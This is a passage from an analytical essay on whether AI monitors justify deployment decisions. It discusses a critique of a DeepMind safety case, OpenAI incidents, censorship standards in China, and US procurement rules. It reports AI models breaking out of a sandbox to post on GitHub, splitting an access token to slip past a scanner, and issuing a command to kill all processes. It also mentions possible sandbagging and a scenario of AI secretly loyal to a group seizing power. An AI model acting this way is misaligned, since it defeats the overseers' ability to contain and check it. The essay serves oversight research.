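The CrowdStrike example refutes the claim as DeepMind worded it. Knight Capital's loss is a weaker example because it was below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers chose for severe financial harm. DeepMind could narrow its claim to people who cause harm deliberately, and the two accidents wouldn't disprove that. But it would need evidence for the narrower claim, and the reviewers found only a short argument by analogy with human employees.

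On the second premise, Barrett and colleagues asked how much more likely the test results would be if the model lacked an ability than if it had it. They judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model didn't show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked them in deployment, which is the claim that matters. They gave no numerical estimates because the necessary probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped.

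They then wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments against the safety case:

- The tests can't carry the conclusion. DeepMind hadn't ruled out that the model was underperforming on purpose, and the tests didn't settle what it could do with extra tools and accumulated context.
- Human oversight is a weaker barrier than DeepMind assumed. AI systems can act faster than employees, produce more than people can review, and make the same mistake in many places at once. Reviewers also get tired and defer to machines.
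- Tests of the product are not enough on their own. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine also require evidence about how an organisation develops and runs its systems.

In the first of these, Barrett and colleagues also argue that behavioural tests of black-box models can't alone provide enough assurance for a high-stakes deployment. They base this on experience in other safety-critical industries and cite earlier work by Bloomfield, one of the reviewers. Their argument is informed opinion rather than a new measurement, although the statistical limits on clean records support the same conclusion.

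DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the review's main text contains no response to the criticisms. It is unclear whether DeepMind used the safety case when it decided to deploy the model or meant it only as research. The episode therefore shows that a careful developer can claim more than its evidence supports, but not that the claim led to a release. The reviewers, who had set out to show that the system was unsafe, still praised DeepMind for stating its argument openly and publishing its tests.

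### When monitoring does affect the decision

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a decision in which monitoring clearly mattered. It concerned a model that can work on a problem for very long periods, which staff had been using inside the company. In one test, the model was supposed to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions told entrants to submit their work on the public site GitHub. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the enclosed environment meant to block outside access, and then posted its work on GitHub.

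In another case, the model tried to fetch other systems' private solutions from a server. A scanner blocked the attempt after recognising an access token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them while its program ran, so that the whole token was never visible to the scanner. A monitor that reviews actions one at a time can approve each piece.

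OpenAI paused access to the model. It then trained the model to retain instructions for longer, built new tests from the failures, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user. To check these safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access.

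Here a monitor helped persuade OpenAI to use a system again, which is the third link in the chain. The replay calls for caution, although it isn't evidence that OpenAI overrated the monitor. OpenAI doesn't say how many situations it replayed or what share of bad actions was caught. The model had also already failed in those situations, and OpenAI had used observed failures to improve its safeguards, so a new kind of failure could be harder to catch.

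The severity ratings are debatable too. One of the missed actions was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out. Rating it by its outcome makes the monitor look better than rating it by what the model tried to do. The same command might succeed next time.

The user decides whether a paused session may continue. That is sensible when the monitor raises many false alarms, but the user is also the person who most wants the work finished. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. Readers can't use that to put an upper limit on the rate of serious circumvention without knowing the number of sessions and the monitor's sensitivity.

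When OpenAI expanded its monitoring in August, it also tightened network restrictions and removed shared services that could be vulnerable, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that by November the company considered it responsible to train its frontier models only without live internet access. These decisions to add safeguards alongside monitoring count against the overconfidence chain, at least at a company that had just had a very public failure.

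None of the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and METR have described shows an overrated monitor leading to an unsafe release. OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o after reassuring tests and a user trial, but neither was a form of monitoring. The Hugging Face attack is closer in one respect, because OpenAI put too much trust in a sandbox and ran the agents without their usual hacking filters. However, the sandbox was a form of containment rather than monitoring, and OpenAI was only testing the agents.

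This absence is weak evidence that the chain is rare. To recognise a case, an outsider would have to know how much protection the decision-makers expected from the monitor and what they would have done without it, and companies seldom publish either. For now, the claim that overconfidence in monitoring leads to unsafe releases is a plausible prediction. The second link in the chain is well supported, but there is little direct evidence for the rest.

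### The case for imperfect monitors

A company that won't use a monitor until it is proven reliable might wait a long time, and its agents could be running unmonitored in the meantime. OpenAI's reasoning monitors weren't running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has since replayed the incident with its expanded system. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the system could have alerted staff about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. Replays make a monitor look better than it is, but even a much worse one would have had many chances to raise an alarm in 30 hours.

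A live case in September gives better evidence, because monitoring led a company to halt training. An OpenAI model got onto the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The Tribune adds that OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days.

Even the sepsis model helped some patients. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis Early Warning System in the Emergency Department Setting* (Tarabichi et al., 2022) describes a randomised trial with about 600 emergency patients at a hospital in Cleveland. The hospital added the model's alerts to its usual care and sent them to doctors and a pharmacist, who could act on them. Patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours with the alerts, compared with 3.0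 hours without them.

OpenAI argues more broadly for releasing systems under monitoring. It says no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so a company should start with limited access, watch closely, and turn the failures it finds into new tests. The case of the long-running model supports this, since the existing tests missed its worst behaviour, which then appeared in use.

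Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, welcomes the pause but objects to the method. He warns that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". One reason to take this seriously is that the record looks cleaner after every patch, whether or not unnoticed failures have become rarer.

OpenAI now has a partial way to estimate how many violations its monitoring misses. Its system first screens activity with probes of the model's internals, which take little compute. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, a random 5% of the activity that passes this screen still goes to the next reviewer, an AI model. If the probes miss 100 violations, about five should turn up in the sample, so multiplying the number found by 20 estimates the total missed. This works only for violations that the reviewer can recognise.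 Activity from some training runs and from the internal use of OpenAI's coding agent Codex skips the probes and goes straight to that reviewer. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also lists simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming among its checks on the system.

Much of the disagreement can be resolved by asking which decision the monitor is supposed to justify. A confirmed alarm is good evidence of a problem even if nobody knows the monitor's sensitivity, but a lack of alarms is good evidence that there is no problem only if the sensitivity is known. A poor monitor can therefore justify stopping a system even when it is nowhere near good enough to justify expanding one. The owner loses little by installing it, as long as they don't expand the system because the monitor has raised no alarms.

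Expanding in small steps limits the damage from a wrong estimate, but less than it seems to. If the owner increases the agent's work by half, c has to be only about 0.33 to keep harm from rising. After five such increases, the agent has 7.6 times its original work, and c has to be almost 0.87 to keep harm at its original level. The owner should compare each step with the starting point and measure c again before taking it, because new suppliers may bring new kinds of fraud.

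### What a deployer should state

The owner can expose overconfidence by writing down the beliefs that go into c and what they will do if those beliefs are wrong. The table shows an invented example for the purchasing agent.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule | No payment above $10,000 without human authorisation. The monitor doesn't check for leaked bank details. |
| Coverage | 94% of payments reach the monitor, based on a comparison with bank statements. |
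| Sensitivity by failure type | It flagged 95 of 100 planted payments with no authorisation, and 40 of 100 with a forged one. |
| Response time | In drills, staff stopped the agent 50 minutes after the payment on weekdays and nine hours after it on a Saturday night. |
| Reversibility of harm | The company can usually recover an overpayment to a regular supplier, but not a transfer to a fraudster. |
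| Stopping conditions | The agent stops paying if the monitor fails, if the model changes, or after two confirmed violations in a month. |

If forgeries are rare today, the monitor's overall sensitivity could still be close to 95%. But the owner plans to take on many unfamiliar suppliers, which would probably make forgeries more common and so lower c.

A 50-minute response is fast enough for an overpayment to a regular supplier. But if a transfer can't be recovered after ten minutes, that response will almost always come too late, however good the monitor is, so the payment system still has to hold the money before sending it.

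A published response time may cover only part of the delay. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that can halt jobs on its research computers. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that Control Room can take up to 35 seconds to prevent further output after it receives an instruction to stop. That figure excludes the time a person or an automated system needs to notice the problem and decide to act. In the September incident, 18 minutes passed before a person began to look. A manager who remembers only the 35-second figure could believe the protection is about 30 times faster than it is.

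Control Room does have a feature worth copying. If it stops working, it refuses all requests from the research jobs, so a fault stops the agents instead of leaving them unsupervised.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that AI developers will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

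Several of its proposals correspond to entries in the owner's statement. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a live monitor with high recall (sensitivity), an alert system that can pause a run automatically, and transcripts that nobody can alter afterwards. As Bu Shuqing explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the monitor should catch known types of misbehaviour, and a run should pause if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. Developers should also have a plan for pausing all affected training when they discover something that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole.

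Nobody can put "high recall" into the formula without a number for each type of failure. The limitation to known types also matters, because the long-running model's failures were new to OpenAI when it found them.

In other respects, the proposal asks for more than the owner's statement does. Somebody from another team would write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case, and the training team would have to answer it. The case would then go to senior leaders in research and safety, any of whom could veto the run. This would give at least one person inside the company the job that Barrett and colleagues did from outside. However, they all work for the same company. Bu reports that their performance reviews would include responsibility for safety, which could encourage them either to be cautious or to produce a tidy-looking document.

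The proposal covers only reinforcement learning training, not the use of finished models by staff or customers. OpenAI has since gone somewhat further. According to Raj, every research job in which an AI agent runs must now have an approved safety case linked to it in Control Room. According to OpenAI's account of 18 November, a model also needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. Around the start of December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested shared industry standards under which a model could pass a first capability threshold only if people could still monitor it well enough. They cited the company's finding that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

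The quality of monitoring would then limit growth, in line with the formula. Developers would also have a strong commercial reason to report a high figure, so somebody else should check it. Charnock and colleagues recommend that independent evaluators work inside AI companies continuously, test whether monitors cover the important activity and flag harm reliably, and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to hosting such evaluators.

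The law requires less detail. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. Organisations that deploy the systems will have to monitor them according to the provider's instructions, keep logs for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think a system presents a serious risk. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

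The Act requires monitoring but doesn't set a minimum detection rate. It also requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on it. Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions and training didn't prevent that tendency, so a company could comply and still have reviewers who approve whatever the system suggests. Testing reviewers with planted violations would reveal the problem, but the Act doesn't require such tests.

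Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have duties under the Act to assess serious risks and report incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's processes for the EU and California to released models, and in some cases to internal use where a model might circumvent oversight. In Illinois, SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Charnock and colleagues. The auditor checks compliance with the law, which is different from measuring how many violations a monitor misses.

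EU law requires makers of medical devices to keep checking their products after sale. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, doubt that research on AI agents is ready to support similar expectations. Of the 262 papers they classified, 105 dealt mainly with agents' behaviour and only 14 with whether evidence about an agent stays valid over time. A deployer therefore has few established methods for deciding when last year's sensitivity figure is no longer valid, and repeating the test on a fixed date is a reasonable substitute.

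The bank's loan model from earlier would count as high-risk because the Act lists decisions about people's creditworthiness among its sensitive uses. An agent that pays company invoices probably wouldn't, so its owner is unlikely to face these monitoring duties even in 2028. The owner would therefore write the statement in the table only by choice or if a customer, insurer or auditor asked for it.

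## Checking whose rules the monitor enforces

A company could truthfully fill in such a statement for a rule that nobody should enforce. The company discussed earlier told its agent never to pay suppliers who complained. Its monitor might receive every payment, flag 95% of those that go to complainers, and alert staff within a minute. These figures would show only how effectively the company cheats its suppliers.

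### One template, two rules

In the method that Alamdari and colleagues describe, the specification is an input to the monitor, just as the trace is. Anyone who can edit the specification can replace it, and the rest of the program runs as before. Take the template "whenever a user asks about X, the system does not answer". In temporal logic, it becomes:

□(asks_X → not answers)

Let X first be the synthesis of a nerve agent, and then the bribes that a government's ministers have taken.

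| What happens | Verdict if X is weapon synthesis | Verdict if X is the government's misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks about something else and the system answers | Undecided | Undecided |
| The user asks about X and the system refuses | Undecided | Undecided |
| The user asks about X and the system answers | Violated | Violated |

The verdicts are the same because the logic receives only the truth values of *asks_X* and *answers*, not a description of X. The labeller needs a new description of X, but the same language model can read either one. It might be less accurate on one subject, since a joke about a minister is harder to classify than a request for a recipe. But no step checks whether the rule is justified.

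Rules are easy to add to such a monitor, which helps a censor with a new list every week as much as it helps a company whose legal duties change.

A second monitor could reject any rule that protects officials from criticism, but someone would have to write that monitor's specification too, and anyone who controls the first specification could probably edit the second. Alamdari and colleagues accept that writing a specification means choosing "whose interests to prioritize". They also cite research finding that the people harmed by AI systems rarely take part in audits.

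### Three uses for a harmful rule

Someone with a harmful rule could use these methods for different purposes:

- **Testing before release.** A developer sends the model forbidden questions, counts the answers, and retrains it until few remain.
- **Enforcement in operation.** A live monitor blocks forbidden answers. It can also record who asked, which a government could use against them.
- **Proof of loyalty.** A ruler or chief executive wants evidence that a system will obey them when it matters.

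A censor can tolerate some failures, because blocking most answers already keeps most people from the information. Loyalty is much harder to prove, because a ruler who plans to give an unlawful order needs the system to obey on that one occasion. Like the purchasing agent's owner, the ruler has difficulty relying on a clean record. By the rule of three, 300 obedient rehearsals are still compatible with a refusal rate of 1%, and the system may recognise the rehearsals as tests.

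### China's test for public AI services

China has included political content in a published safety test. TC260, its national cybersecurity standards committee, set out an early version in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard based on it, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Its stated reason is that generative AI is now widely used and has created many new risks, so providers need a safety baseline. The standard is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

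The standard lists 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values", including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five business misconduct such as revealing trade secrets, and seven other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two apply to sensitive services such as medical information, and are answers that are seriously inaccurate and answers that are useless. Many of these risks would appear on a safety list in any country. The 2024 document also included a warning to providers about AI that could help create biological or chemical weapons, so it covered both versions of the template.

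Providers build their own banks of test questions, which the standard expects them to update at least once a month. The main tests of a model's answers are:

| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe content | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions on political content and discrimination | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
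| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions on subjects including China's political system, history and heroic martyrs | 300 | The model refuses no more than 5% |

The third test stops a provider from passing by making its model refuse every question about politics. The model has to discuss the political system without producing content that the first test forbids, which probably pushes developers towards approved answers as well as refusals.

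The pass marks are too loose to show that a model complies with any particular rule, good or bad. Suppose the content and refusal banks are both the minimum size, with the minimum number of questions on each risk. A model that failed every question about inciting separatism but passed all the others would still score about 97.5% on the content test and 96% on the refusal test. The same is true of sex discrimination.

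Once a service is running, the standard also requires providers to check what users type, suspend people who repeatedly enter forbidden content, and employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. Those staff must keep up with national policy. The 2024 document set the limit at three forbidden entries in a row or five in a day, while the newer one lets providers choose the number and requires them to announce the rule.

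Critics object to the definition of safety. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a companion draft on training data as *Cybersecurity Technology*. In its introduction, CSET explains that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China. A model's high "safety" score could therefore reflect fewer dangerous instructions, less political criticism, or both. In its introduction to the 2025 standard, CSET also doubts that China can enforce the standard's stricter measures, given the intense competition between Chinese AI companies.

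### Huawei's compliance figures

In September 2025, Huawei announced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a modified version of an open model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Huawei built it with Zhejiang University, apparently without DeepSeek's involvement. Huawei's cloud company and the university both helped draft the 2024 and 2025 safety documents.

According to Huawei's own results, which Baptista reported for Reuters, the model was "nearly 100% successful" against common harms, including toxic speech, politically sensitive content and incitement to illegal acts. Its success rate fell to 40% when testers disguised their requests with role-play, invented scenarios or coded text. Huawei put the model's overall defence at 83%, which it said was 8% to 15% better than several other models, and said the changes reduced performance by less than 1%.

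News reports applied the "nearly 100%" figure to political topics, but Huawei's statement covered a mixture of harms. *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025) mentions 14 kinds of threat. Neither report gives a separate figure for political content, so readers can't tell how reliably the model avoids it.

Whether the drop to 40% is bad depends on what the rule prohibits. If the rule blocked requests about weapon synthesis, most disguised requests would succeed, which would be alarming, and a better filter would make people safer. If it blocked questions about official corruption, a patient citizen could still get an answer, and a better filter would leave people less informed.

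### The US order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order on political bias in AI, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The order's stated reason is that Americans will need reliable answers from AI, and that developers make models less accurate when they build social agendas into them. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in its pictures, which a historian of any political persuasion would call a mistake.

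The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. A model must be truthful and indicate uncertainty, and it must be a neutral tool that doesn't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may still build in ideological judgements that the user asks for or can easily discover.

The order applies to what the federal government buys, while the Chinese standard covers services offered to the public. A company can still sell other customers a model that breaks both of the order's principles, and the order says that the government should hesitate to regulate models on the private market. The Chinese standard also treats some criticism of the state as a safety failure, whereas nothing in the order's principles forbids criticism of the government. The order could still have wider effects, because a developer may not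 want to maintain a separate model for the government. When he signed it, Trump also encouraged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

The Office of Management and Budget followed in December with guidance on checking compliance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). New contracts must include the two principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, which must give staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its own guidance in May. An agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation, and under the order the vendor then pays for removing the model.

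Unlike the Chinese standard, the American guidance sets no pass mark. Agencies must ask for basic documents, such as the vendor's rules on acceptable use. They may also ask for material such as the model's standing instructions, any changes made to satisfy another government's regulations, and the vendor's own tests for bias. One suggested test uses pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester could request a speech praising each party's candidate and compare the results. As with the bank's loan rule, the tester has to compare more than one trace.

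The rule has also changed between documents. The order names DEI as its example of a dogma, but the December guidance omits it. The example reappeared in early 2026 in GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause from the agency that handles much of the government's purchasing. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, that draft called for contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow the principles. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that a revised draft would require contractors to ensure that a model is "developed and monitored" in line with them. If GSA adopts that wording, contractors will have to monitor for compliance with a politically contested rule.

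The order's neutrality requirement could be criticised as one-sided, because the order calls one movement a dogma and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it opposes. A model that accurately summarised research on either subject could meet the truthfulness test and still look ideological to an examiner. Neither the order nor the guidance explains how to decide whether such a summary is ideological.

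Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, supports the aim of unbiased AI but thinks the guidance is too weak to achieve it. Vendors can evaluate themselves, and agencies need to change existing contracts only where practicable. She and other campaigners had told the government that xAI's model Grok broke the neutrality rule by producing claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and casting doubt on the Holocaust's death toll. Agencies kept expanding their use of Grok. xAI's 18-month contract dates from September 2025, so it could run unamended for more than half of the guidance's two-year life.

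Hickok also objects that complaints go to the vendor, which has a conflict of interest. This objection is only partly fair, because the guidance requires agencies to have their own reporting process for staff. It is stronger for members of the public, who may use a government chatbot but have no such process. If the government enforces the rule against some vendors and overlooks violations by others, even a neutrally worded rule will favour one side in practice.

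### Covert loyalty as a scenario

Both governments published their rules, but a small group could give a system a rule that nobody else knows about. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which a small group, such as the leaders of an AI company, secretly makes AI systems loyal to itself. The systems behave normally until powerful institutions, such as the military, rely on them, and then help the group seize power. Past coups needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom might refuse, but sufficiently capable AI could replace these people.

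In such a scenario, the public monitor would check the system against its published specification and find nothing wrong. The group would privately test for its own rule, perhaps "whenever a message contains this password, obey the sender". Because the group knows the password, it could check a private copy of the system with a handful of messages. Outside auditors would have to search for a trigger they had never seen, like the auditors who failed in the secret-loyalty experiments described earlier.

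The group's advantage is smaller once other people run the system. The military might retrain its copy, add new instructions or put a filter in front of it, and any of these could break the hidden loyalty. To check whether the loyalty still works, the group would have to test the deployed copy, and each test would leave the password in the military's logs. An independent log is therefore useful even if nobody yet knows what to look for.

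### Whether better monitoring adds to the danger

One objection to the concern about malicious specifications is that governments and large companies can build their own tools. This is convincing for censorship. Chinese providers had question banks and compliance tests before Alamdari and colleagues published their method, and a state that wanted something similar could hire people to write it, so keeping the method secret would have achieved little.

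Simple filters may also be enough for a censor, who may only need to make forbidden information inconvenient to find. The Chinese standard recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. A filter like this misses disguised questions. A monitor that follows a whole conversation could also catch a question split across several messages. This would help a censor somewhat, just as it would help a developer trying to block weapon instructions.

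Neither objection applies as well to proof of loyalty. A ruler who replaces officers with AI has to worry that the system, rather than the officers, will refuse an order. Reliable checking reduces that worry and so makes it safer for the ruler to delegate.

Suppose a ruler believes there is a 5% chance that a system is disloyal, and will hand over the security forces only if the chance is below 1%. Loyal systems always pass the available test, and the test catches a share s of disloyal ones. After a pass, the chance that the system is disloyal is:

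0.05(1 − s) / (0.05(1 − s) + 0.95)

If s is 50%, the result is about 2.6% and the ruler keeps the human officers. If s is 90%, the result is about 0.5% and the ruler replaces them. The ruler's decision changes at an s of about 81%. With these invented numbers, a mediocre test adds no risk because the officers stay, but a good one leads the ruler to remove an important obstacle to tyranny. A ruler who overrates a mediocre test would also replace the officers, but would be less likely to be obeyed.

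The argument rests on incentives rather than on any known case, but its implication for policy seems sound to me: the better monitors become, the more it matters who can set their rules. Keeping monitors unreliable would be a poor solution, because honest owners would also be unable to check their own agents.

### Safeguards on who writes the rules

Several safeguards could make it harder to give a monitor a harmful rule, but most depend on the operator, meaning the company or government that runs the system.

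| Safeguard | What it can achieve | When the operator is the wrongdoer |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the specification | Outsiders can read the rule and object | Fails if the operator also has a secret rule or ignores objections |
| Outside approval of changes | One manager or intruder can't change the rule alone | Works only if the operator can't dismiss or overrule the approver |
| Limits on access | A supplier can refuse to support harmful uses | Fails if the operator has its own model or can override the supplier |
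| A right of appeal | People can get mistakes corrected | Fails if the operator decides the appeal or hides the rule |

Publication allowed CSET to translate China's standard and Hickok to criticise the American guidance, but it didn't remove the political rules from either. A published rule can also omit important details. One of the 31 risks in China's standard is other content that laws and regulations prohibit, and readers of the standard can't tell which keywords a provider has recently added. Publishing every keyword would solve that problem for political content, but it would also help people evade a filter for weapon instructions. An independent inspector could review the weapons list in private.

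Outside approval has to cover the labeller's instructions as well as the formula. The company that wants to punish suppliers who complain could leave the rule "every valid invoice is eventually paid" unchanged and instruct the labeller that an invoice from a supplier in a dispute isn't valid. An approver who saw only the formula wouldn't notice the change. A company's outside auditor could review both the formula and the instructions, but a government that controls its courts and regulators can choose an approver who always agrees.

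Limits on access work best when the operator depends on a hosted model. They do little against someone who can run an open model, and a powerful customer may refuse them. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) reports that GSA's first draft of the clause would have required AI suppliers to allow any "lawful Government purpose", a condition that Anthropic had disputed with the US defence department. Wilson Sonsini adds that the clause would have overridden a supplier's conflicting commercial terms. The democratic argument for this is that voters elect a government and not its software suppliers. But a government can change what is lawful, so the condition offers least protection when a government is abusing its power.

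Appeals are useful when a monitor misapplies a reasonable rule, for example by blocking a chemistry teacher's question. The Chinese standard requires providers to accept complaints and set time limits for handling them. But a user who complained that a model wouldn't discuss official misconduct would be appealing to a company that has to follow the same rule. Under a covert loyalty, people wouldn't know there was anything to appeal.

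When the operator is the wrongdoer, the most useful safeguards are those it doesn't control, such as a court that can order an inspection, an AI supplier that can withdraw its model, and copies of the logs that the operator can't alter. The suppliers whom the purchasing agent refuses to pay already have such a safeguard, because they can use their own invoices and bank records to take the company to court without seeing its monitor.
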